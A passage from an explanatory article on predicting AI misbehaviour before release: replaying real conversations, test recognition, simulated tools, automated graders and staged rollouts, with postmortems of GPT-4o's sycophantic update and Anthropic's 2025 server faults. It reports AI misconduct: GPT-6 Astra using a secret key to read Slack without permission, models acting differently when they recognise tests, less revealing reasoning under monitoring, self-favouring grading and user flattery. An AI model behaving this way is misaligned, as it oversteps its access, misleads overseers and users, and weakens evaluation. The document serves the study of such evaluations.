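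Dividing the observed rate by the rate in the second replay gives the error from the environment, because the model and the conversations come from the same release. Dividing the second replay's rate by the forecast gives the effect of changed usage, because only the conversations differ. Changed usage alone would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5 in any category, so for calculator hacking the environment must account for a factor of at least eight (21 ÷ 2.5).

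The team suspects that the main cause was software that generated the replayed replies differently from the real product, and says it has since fixed this. If the team is right, the largest errors should shrink, but only forecasts for later models can confirm that. Before a release, the shop could run a similar check by replaying its current assistant's real conversations with that same assistant. If the replay produces far fewer wrong refunds than the real records contain, the test environment needs repair before the shop trusts its forecast for the new version.

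Changes in usage could matter more elsewhere, such as when the shop handles Christmas returns or when a new feature attracts requests that no old conversation contains. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week for a single model than between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations may give the best forecasts, though changes to system prompts during those weeks make the pattern harder to interpret.

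#### Finding a new failure in retrospect

The audit in the third step is meant to find failures that nobody has thought of. When the team applied it to a replay of GPT-5.1, it detected calculator hacking, and Williams and colleagues conclude that it would have done so before release. This is only limited evidence that the audit works. Calculator hacking was an easy case because OpenAI already knew about it and it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1's forecasts. It was also the only new kind of misalignment the team knew of in these conversations, so the result can't show what share of new failures an audit would find.

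For GPT-5.4, the team audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds of misalignment. It calculated that this rules out any new kind more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies, provided that the audit catches everything that occurs at least ten times. That is a strong assumption, because if the auditing model doesn't classify some behaviour as a fault, it will miss that behaviour however often it occurs.

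### Whether models recognise a test

A test is misleading if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. For example, a refund assistant might check every policy carefully when the customer is called Test User and the order number is 12345, but take shortcuts with real customers. Researchers at OpenAI reported in March 2026 that models recognising tests had already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model follows its developers' intentions.

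Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's recognition of tests in three ways. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished conversation and judged whether it came from real use or a test. Monitoring models searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how someone might grade or oversee it.

| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
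|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Handcrafted tests for scheming and cheating | 99.99–100% | 1.2–26.8% | 62–76% |
| Tests of coding and mathematics | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |

The judge could hardly tell replayed conversations from real ones, but it identified nearly every prepared test. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

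These replays were an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model has to continue a conversation in which its predecessor wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice the difference in style and suspect a test. One commenter in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that tool errors and other surprises also lead models to mention a test, in both real and replayed conversations.

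A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of several models. The classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones in every model, yet in at least 93.9% of test samples the models wrote nothing to suggest that they recognised a test. This doesn't prove that the models knew they were being tested, because the real prompts came from ordinary chats and the classifiers may have picked up a difference in style that the models never connected with testing. Still, if a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, that is poor evidence that the test looked real.

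Telling a model that it is in real use does not stop it from suspecting a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models told this in their system prompt still estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were being tested. With an empty system prompt, their estimates were about as high or higher. The wording of the request evidently influenced the models more than the assurance did, which supports testing with real requests.

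### Imitating tools for coding agents

Replay is harder for agents because their next step depends on what their tools return. Live tools are unsuitable for replaying a conversation from March, for example, because the order may already have been refunded and the payment tool would send real money. A coding agent poses the same problem on a larger scale because it makes hundreds of tool calls that read and change files.

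Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to imitate the tools. They took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, when it ran on GPT-5.4, and replayed them with GPT-5.5. The imitating model wrote the reply to each tool call with the help of four sources:

- the record of the original task, so that an identical call could get the same answer as before;
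- a copy of the program code as it stood at the time, in which the imitating model could run commands;
- a searchable collection of tool calls and replies from other conversations;
- access to network services that allowed reading but no changes.

The original record also preserves real faults, such as a brief service outage. It becomes less useful when the new model takes different steps from the old one. If the new refund assistant requests the parcel's tracking history and the old one never did, the imitating model has to find the history elsewhere or invent it.

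To measure realism, the team showed a judge model the real and the imitated continuation of each task and asked which was real. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would choose the imitation half the time. It chose imitations made without the four sources in 11.6% of cases, and those made with all four in 49.5%. However, the team had repeatedly improved the imitation against this kind of judge, and both the judge and the imitating model were based on GPT-5.4, so a different judge might have detected the imitation more often. A convincing imitation can also be wrong in a way that matters, for example by confirming a refund that the real payment tool would have refused.

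A better check is to compare rates of misbehaviour in the replay with the known rates in the real records. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the rates were similar, and OpenAI describes them as just about within the margin of error. This is encouraging, but the sample included only tasks for which the team could recover the complete code.

#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has since made replay part of its release process. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate rates of disallowed content, and warned that such estimates reflect one point in time. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged case,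 a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

The difference between 34 and 73 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is harder to interpret because the models sometimes detected the test. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. The imitation was also less convincing than in the earlier study, and a judge mistook it for the real continuation in 42.6% of comparisons. Since both models replayed the same tasks, Astra must either have detected the test more often or written about it more often when it did.

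When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This excludes only the suspicions that the models wrote down. The monitoring model also based its judgements on the models' reasoning, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so some of Astra's apparent improvement could come from less revealing reasoning. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, a safety lab that ran its own tests of Astra, did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, given how often the model recognised the tests.

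### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models and compared the results with OpenAI's private records.

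The forecasts were less accurate but still informative. They were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This accuracy is enough to find the more common problems but not to settle a close comparison between two models.

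Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at about the same rate on WildChat as in real use. The chats predate the model by more than a year, so old conversations could reveal a new model's own habit. Forecasts were much worse for six categories involving agents and tools, including invented tool results and false claims of finished work. WildChat contains few conversations involving agents or tools. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

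Outsiders also lack access to the private reasoning that OpenAI's graders read. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled in one category, concealed uncertainty. It is hard to tell that a confident answer hides doubt without reading the reasoning behind it.

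Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. They are unsure why. Ordinary chats may reveal something about behaviour in high-stakes situations, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using another OpenAI model as the judge gave almost the same ranking, but it could share that bias.

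### Failures too rare to appear

Even a perfect replay can miss a rare failure. If a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a random sample of 1 million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

More than nine times out of ten, the developer would see no sign of the fault. After release, the same fault would occur about ten times in a month of 100 million conversations.

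A sample without failures does set an upper limit on how common a failure can be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound.

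| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

If the shop replays 1,000 conversations and finds no refund to the wrong person, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At 10,000 conversations a day, that would be 30 wrong refunds. The bound holds only if the conversations are a random sample of future use and the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ n.

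OpenAI puts the practical limit of its own experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest going further by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. For example, suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves two customers with similar names, and that the new refund assistant pays the wrong one in 2% of those. The overall rate is

0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000

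A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about ten with similar names and most likely no wrong refund. If the shop searched its records for 1,000 conversations with similar names and replayed those, it would expect about 20 wrong refunds and could calculate the overall rate from them. But the shop has to suspect that similar names cause errors before it can search for them, and replaying old conversations can't reveal a failure that arises only with a feature the old assistant lacked. Williams and colleagues and OpenAI therefore recommend keeping deliberately difficult tests alongside the replay.

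## Grading outputs with automated graders and expert labels

Fault tests, simulated conversations and replays all need a way to identify failed outputs. A program can check whether a refund is in the shop's database, but it can't determine whether a reply explains the policy correctly or promises money the shop doesn't owe. People can judge such replies, but not 10,000 conversations a day. Developers therefore use automated graders for much of this work, but the graders' mistakes affect every result, and a larger sample doesn't correct them.

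### From written criteria to a frozen grader

Suppose the shop wants to know how often its assistant promises a refund that the customer will not get. Building a grader for this takes six steps:

1. The team writes the criterion as a yes-or-no question: does the reply promise a refund that the policy forbids or that the tools did not make?
2. At least two people who know the policy label the same few hundred conversations separately, then discuss the ones on which they differ.
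3. An engineer turns the criterion into instructions for the grader, which also receives the policy and the tool records.
4. The team compares the grader's verdicts with the labels.
5. It reads the disagreements, corrects the instructions, the criterion or the labels, and compares again.
6. Once the grader does well on labelled conversations that played no part in the revisions, the team freezes its model, instructions and settings.

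The last step needs fresh conversations because an engineer can revise the instructions until they fit one set of labels and nothing else.

In *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) concludes that task-specific criteria improve agreement between automated and human graders more than anything else. Nagl also found that studies rarely report how much the human graders agreed with each other, which makes the studies' results hard to interpret.

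### Sensitivity, false positives and chance agreement

A grader can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags wrongly. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a grader with people who checked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official answers:

| | People: wrong | People: correct |
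|---|---|---|
| Grader: wrong | 27.1% | 10.8% |
| Grader: correct | 0.9% | 61.2% |

sensitivity = 27.1 ÷ (27.1 + 0.9) ≈ 97%

false-positive rate = 10.8 ÷ (10.8 + 61.2) = 15%

The automated grader flagged almost every wrong answer but also rejected 15% of the correct ones, including some that were vague. This raised its estimate of the error rate to 37.9%, compared with 28% from human graders.

The two sides agreed on 88.3% of answers, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

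κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept the same share of each verdict but assigned them at random. Here it is about 55%, so kappa is about 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Kappa depends on how common failures are. A grader with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate has a kappa of 0.89 when half the outputs are failures. When only 1 in 1,000 is a failure, the same grader's kappa is 0.15, although it is right 99% of the time. Raw agreement is also misleading when failures are this rare, since a grader that never flags anything would be right 99.9% of the time. In one comparison from *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), two graders each accepted only one of 83 answers. Kappa was slightly below zero, even though they agreed on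 nearly all the answers. A team should therefore report sensitivity and the false-positive rate alongside any agreement score.

### False alarms at low failure rates

Suppose the assistant makes a false promise in 1 of every 1,000 replies, and the shop's grader has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. In 100,000 replies, the expected results are:

| | False promises | Sound replies | Total |
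|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The grader flags 1.09% of replies, about eleven times the true failure rate, and only about 8% of the flagged replies are real failures. The flagged rate is also a poor warning signal, because it would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18% if a new version made twice as many false promises.

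Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the shop, this gives the right answer:

(0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001

In practice, the shop has to estimate the false-positive rate, and small errors in that estimate make the corrected failure rate unreliable. An estimate of 0.9% instead of 1% doubles the corrected rate, while an estimate of 1.1% makes it negative. Even with 1,000 labelled sound replies, the standard error of the false-positive rate is about 0.3 percentage points, three times the failure rate the shop is trying to measure.

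When failures are rare, it is better to have people check the flagged replies. They would read 1,089 replies instead of 100,000 and find the 90 real failures among them. Dividing 90 by the grader's sensitivity gives an estimate of 100 failures in total. Sensitivity is hard to measure too, because the ten missed failures are scattered among almost 99,000 unflagged replies, and a random sample of 1,000 of those would probably contain none. The shop could write false promises into real replies and count how many the grader catches, though invented failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

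The correction works better when failures are common. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. With 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals from the raw scores almost never did. But on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, none of the seven graders they examined was accurate enough to beat a direct estimate from the same number of human labels. A small model was accurate enough to do so on an easier benchmark.

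The correction remains valid when the failure rate changes, as long as the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same. A new version of the assistant can change those rates by making mistakes that are harder to notice. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, tested whether automated graders could replace a human reviewer. Measured against one expert's marks, GPT-5.4-mini passed this test on solutions written by people but failed it on solutions written by models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one set of labels to correct the scores of several models without a specific justification. The shop should label a new sample for each major version.

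### Agreement with experts and among experts

In medicine, published agreement between automated graders and experts is often high. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports 66% to 96% agreement across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. The type of task explains some of the spread. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) gives 0.82 to 0.93 for structured work such as extracting facts from records, but 0.47 to 0.71 for diagnosis and safety. Agreement also depends on which expert judgments are used as the reference. One grader in the first review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%.

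An automated grader's agreement with experts means little unless we also know how often the experts agree with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) measures both on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations, in which doctors marked individual criteria as met or not met. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts compared pairs of documents from their own occupations, spending over an hour on each pair. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations. Automated graders and clinicians then judged whether each reply handled the missing information properly, for instance by asking a question.

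| Source | Measure | Experts with each other | Graders with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MeditronFO* | Macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| *GDPval* | Raw agreement | 71% | 66% |
| Afrasyab | Kappa | 0.47 | 0.26–0.55 |

Automated graders in these fields therefore agree with experts almost as often as experts agree with each other, largely because the experts disagree so much. Graders can still be consistently stricter or more lenient than experts. Afrasyab's four graders accepted 66% to 84% of 50 replies, while two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%. All four graders were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only one was clearly more lenient than the second clinician. The stricter clinician also rejected about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four graders had accepted. The sample is small, and some of the shortened messages could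 still be answered as they stood.

An overall agreement score can also hide a criterion that the grader handles badly. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns chatbot users with signs of psychosis, compared three graders with clinicians' consensus. The graders' overall kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but their kappas for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.

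Some teams base their standard for a grader on how well experts agree with each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, uses the agreement between two physicians, who gave the same label to 75.6% of items, as its reference line. Among graders that are not clearly worse than the best candidate, it gives priority to one that runs in the team's own laboratory, and then to the cheapest. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) accepts a grader if it scores at least as well as the lower quartile of its physician reviewers, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. Under the second condition, a poor grader is more likely to pass when the sample is small, because the interval is wider.

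#### Why experts disagree

Differences in strictness between individual doctors explain very little of their disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The doctor's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in labels, the criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving labellers fuller information should therefore help, but probably only a little, since these two problems explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

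Lawyers disagree widely too. Nagl cites a German study in which 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 practice exams on an 18-point scale. The highest and lowest marks for the same exam differed by 6.5 points on average. In a 1968 study of 17 American law professors, a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17. Because an average is much more reliable than a single grade, a grader can match a panel's average well even if the panel's members rarely agree.

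A grader can also match the majority and miss a legitimate minority view. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 models mark 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Examiners and models agreed well where the marking rules were clear. The rules did not cover answers that reached the correct conclusion but left out a decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the models, 22 marked close to the majority and none consistently marked like the third examiner. The split rests on three answers to one question, but it shows how close agreement between graders can hide a gap in the rules. If the shop's policy doesn't specify whether "we will look into it" counts as a promise, the shop has to decide, because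 more graders won't settle it.

### A preference for a model's own output

Automated graders tend to favour text from the model they are built on. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. A model's answers might deserve a high rank, so the team compared different graders' rankings of the same answer:

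rank bias = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the model itself

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. It remained when the team removed the grading criteria, and shrank by less than a tenth of a place when the team revealed which model wrote each answer. The models therefore seem to respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning rather than to a name.

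Longer answers also ranked higher, by 1.31 places for each doubling in length. A longer answer may be more complete, but Ansari and colleagues had not finished the doctors' review that could show whether longer answers deserved their higher ranks.

Models can favor their own outputs even when the grading criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether code had passed tests whose results were already known. When code had failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to report a pass if the code was its own rather than an unrelated model's. Such mistakes were rare, since GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. Part of the gap arises because a strong model's errors are harder to spot, but among code of similar difficulty the ratio was still 7 to 15 in three of four groups. On HealthBench, GPT-5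 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, enough to change a close ranking. In another test, a majority vote of five models from different developers reduced the bias but did not remove it.

In Afrasyab's study, this kind of preference may have changed a ranking. When GPT-5.5 was the grader, it judged 14% of its own replies overconfident and ranked second of four models. The other three graders judged 30% of its replies overconfident, and it ranked third when all four graders were used. However, GPT-5.5 was a lenient grader in general, and its extra leniency toward its own replies could be due to chance. If the shop's assistant and grader use models from the same developer, the shop should repeat important comparisons with a grader from another developer, as *JHealthBench-L* requires for its rankings.

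Scores from a new grader are not directly comparable with earlier scores. *MeditronFO* compares its own grades for one model with OpenAI's published ones. Its grader scored the model 6.4 points lower on one part of HealthBench but higher on the others, so no fixed adjustment can make the two sets of scores comparable.

### Criteria that change as people read

People may change their grading criteria as they read outputs, but the six steps assume that a team knows what it wants beforehand. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build graders for a system that extracts names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later accepted outputs in which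 most items were proper nouns. One gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call these changes in criteria "criteria drift". They argue that more time would not necessarily end it, because people adapt their criteria to the outputs they see.

Later work treats such changes as a normal part of development. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) built a tool for revising a system's instructions and its test set together. When an output is wrong, the user explains why, and the tool generates similar cases for the user to label. In a 16-person study, people wrote more specific instructions and built larger test sets with this tool than with a simpler one. This was a short laboratory study, so it can't show whether criteria stop changing over months of use.

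Comparisons over time, such as the one between forecast and outcome in deployment simulation, require a frozen grader, but a frozen grader keeps applying the old criterion after the team changes it. Suppose the shop decides in June that "we will look into it" counts as a promise. The old grader will keep missing these replies, while a new one will find more failures even if the assistant hasn't changed. The team can relabel its sample under the new rule, then run both graders on the same stored conversations. If the old grader flags 2% and the new one flags 3%, the extra percentage point comes from the change in grader, and the team won't mistake it for a regression in the assistant.

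### GitHub's password checker

GitHub defined the decision its tests had to support before it adjusted any prompt or model. Its system filters out false alarms, and suppressing an alert about a real password is worse than showing a developer an unnecessary one. The team therefore set a limit on how far recall (another name for sensitivity) could fall. It then chose the configuration that removed the most false alarms within that limit and had acceptable speed, cost and reliability. GitHub does not say where it set the limit, so outsiders can't judge how many real passwords the system might miss as a result of cutting false alarms by 95%.

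Labels from real use turned out to be unreliable. A developer who dismisses an alert may have found it to be false, replaced the password, accepted the risk or needed to get on with other work. GitHub had people review important and ambiguous groups of cases. The shop would have the same problem if it assumed that every closed complaint meant a satisfied customer.

GitHub recommends using an automated grader mainly to decide which cases people should read. The grader handles clear, low-risk cases, while people review those where its grade is uncertain or conflicts with the existing label, or where a mistake would have serious consequences. Reviewers also sort errors by source, since a wrong label needs a different fix from a badly worded prompt. GitHub also advises regularly checking a sample of the clear cases, because people who see only the difficult ones will miss the grader's confident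 mistakes.

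## Staged release and three failures that passed it

A version of the refund assistant that does well on prepared tasks can still fail with real customers. Developers therefore release new versions in stages, starting with their own staff and a small group of customers, and return to the old version if something goes wrong. In 2025 and 2026, three failures at OpenAI and Anthropic got past such checks and reached the public. Both companies published postmortems, which explain what failed, what caused it and why the developer's checks missed it.

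### From offline evaluation to rollback

Companies name and order the stages differently, but most use something like this:

| Stage | What happens | Faults it can catch | Faults it often misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | The new version attempts prepared tasks | Losses on tasks the team thought to include | Small losses, and anything outside the tasks |
| Hands-on testing | Staff use the new version and describe what they notice | Odd habits that nobody had written a test for | Rare faults, and faults that depend on a customer's settings |
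| A/B test | Randomly chosen customers get the old or the new version | Changes in what customers do and how they rate replies | Harm that customers enjoy or can't see |
| Canary release | A small share of traffic goes to the new version for a short time | Crashes, errors and slow replies | Small losses of quality |
| Gradual rollout | The share grows in steps | Faults that need heavy traffic or unusual requests | Faults that a later change sets off |

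For an A/B test, the shop might give 5% of its customers the new assistant and compare them with another 5% who keep the old one. Because customers are assigned at random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the assistant. Comparing results from before and after the release is less reliable. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide written for ordinary software, points out that people use a service differently on weekdays and at weekends, so such a comparison mixes changes in the software with changes in its use. Each customer should also stay on one version, since a reply from one version affects what the customer writes next.

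A/B tests take days or weeks, according to Anthropic, and show little about why a measure changed unless someone reads the conversations. Their results also depend heavily on which measure is used. For example, if the new assistant promises refunds that never arrive, its thumbs-up rate may well rise in the first week.

A canary release is a quicker check for a version that is plainly broken. In Google's worked example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests but gets only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate rises by one percentage point (0.20 × 0.05). At the shop's 10,000 conversations a day, that would mean 100 failures, compared with 2,000 if every conversation went to the faulty version. But a one-point rise is easy to overlook, so the team has to chart the two versions separately.

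Google recommends starting with a very small group and the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, then moving to larger groups and subtler measures. It suggests tracking no more than about a dozen measures, because each needs a limit strict enough to stop bad releases but loose enough to let good ones through. A canary that runs only at three in the morning won't reveal faults that depend on heavy traffic, and a team that judges a 30-minute canary by the past hour's errors will blame it for errors that occurred before it began.

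The shop could avoid exposing customers to the new version by sending it copies of live requests and discarding its replies. As with replayed conversations, the new version must not reach the real payment tool, and the test covers single replies rather than whole conversations.

Rollback is fastest when the old version is still running, because engineers only have to redirect traffic. Keeping both versions running requires twice as much hardware during the release. Rollback cannot recover refunds that the faulty version has already sent.

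Anthropic compares these checks to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice may stop a fault that passes through a hole in another. If three checks each miss 20% of faults independently, only 0.8% (0.2³) get past all three. If all three miss the same faults, 20% still get through.

### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, too eager to please. The updated model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

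The problem arose in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model writes replies and software adjusts it towards the higher-rated ones. The ratings come from several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic.

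The update then went through the usual checks. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on those impressions alone, and released it because of the positive signals from users.

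In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) cite current and former employees who said that engineers had made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. The winner, known internally as HH, got better ratings, and its users were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH prolonged conversations and praised the user too much. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss it.

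The rollout began on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Complaints followed at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

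The rollback did not remove the problem completely. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG, which was also too flattering, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The company kept it because returning to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

A larger A/B test would only have shown with more certainty that users liked HH. Users' approval was both a reward in training and the measure in the test, so the test was badly suited to exposing a model that had learned to seek approval too much. Testers could have checked for this directly by giving the model foolish plans and counting how often it praised them. Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

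OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, block a release even when A/B test results look good. It also planned an optional early test for users willing to give detailed feedback, and said it would announce even subtle updates.

### Anthropic's server faults in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. The complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback until they grew more frequent late in the month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes them to three overlapping faults in the servers and their software.

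#### The routing error

From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 mistakenly went to servers set up for a forthcoming million-token context window. The error affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how traffic was spread across servers accidentally sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

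About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing. An average over all users doesn't show this difference.

It also makes the loss look tiny. Anthropic does not say how much worse the misrouted answers were, but suppose the model solved 80% of tasks on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall success rate would fall by 0.16 percentage points, and a test would need almost a million requests in each group to detect the drop reliably. With 16% misrouted, the rate would fall by 3.2 points.

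#### Corrupted output and the compiler bug

Starting on August 25, a wrong setting on one type of server chip occasionally caused the servers to give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English question might get an answer with a Thai word in the middle, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Engineers rolled back the change on September 2, and Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before each release.

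The compiler bug was much harder to find. A compiler translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. Claude models are too large for one chip, so several chips split the calculation of token probabilities and then jointly identify the most probable tokens. The model used 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32-bit numbers for speed. Different parts of the calculation could then produce different results for which token was most probable, and sometimes the calculation left out the most probable token.

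Engineers had noticed the missing token at temperature zero in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 they corrected the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method returned completely wrong results with certain batch sizes and model settings.

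Whether the bug appeared depended on what the chip had calculated just before and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on September 4. It undid the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported matching symptoms. It also did so for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers could not reproduce the bug on that model. It then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

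#### Why evaluations and canaries missed them

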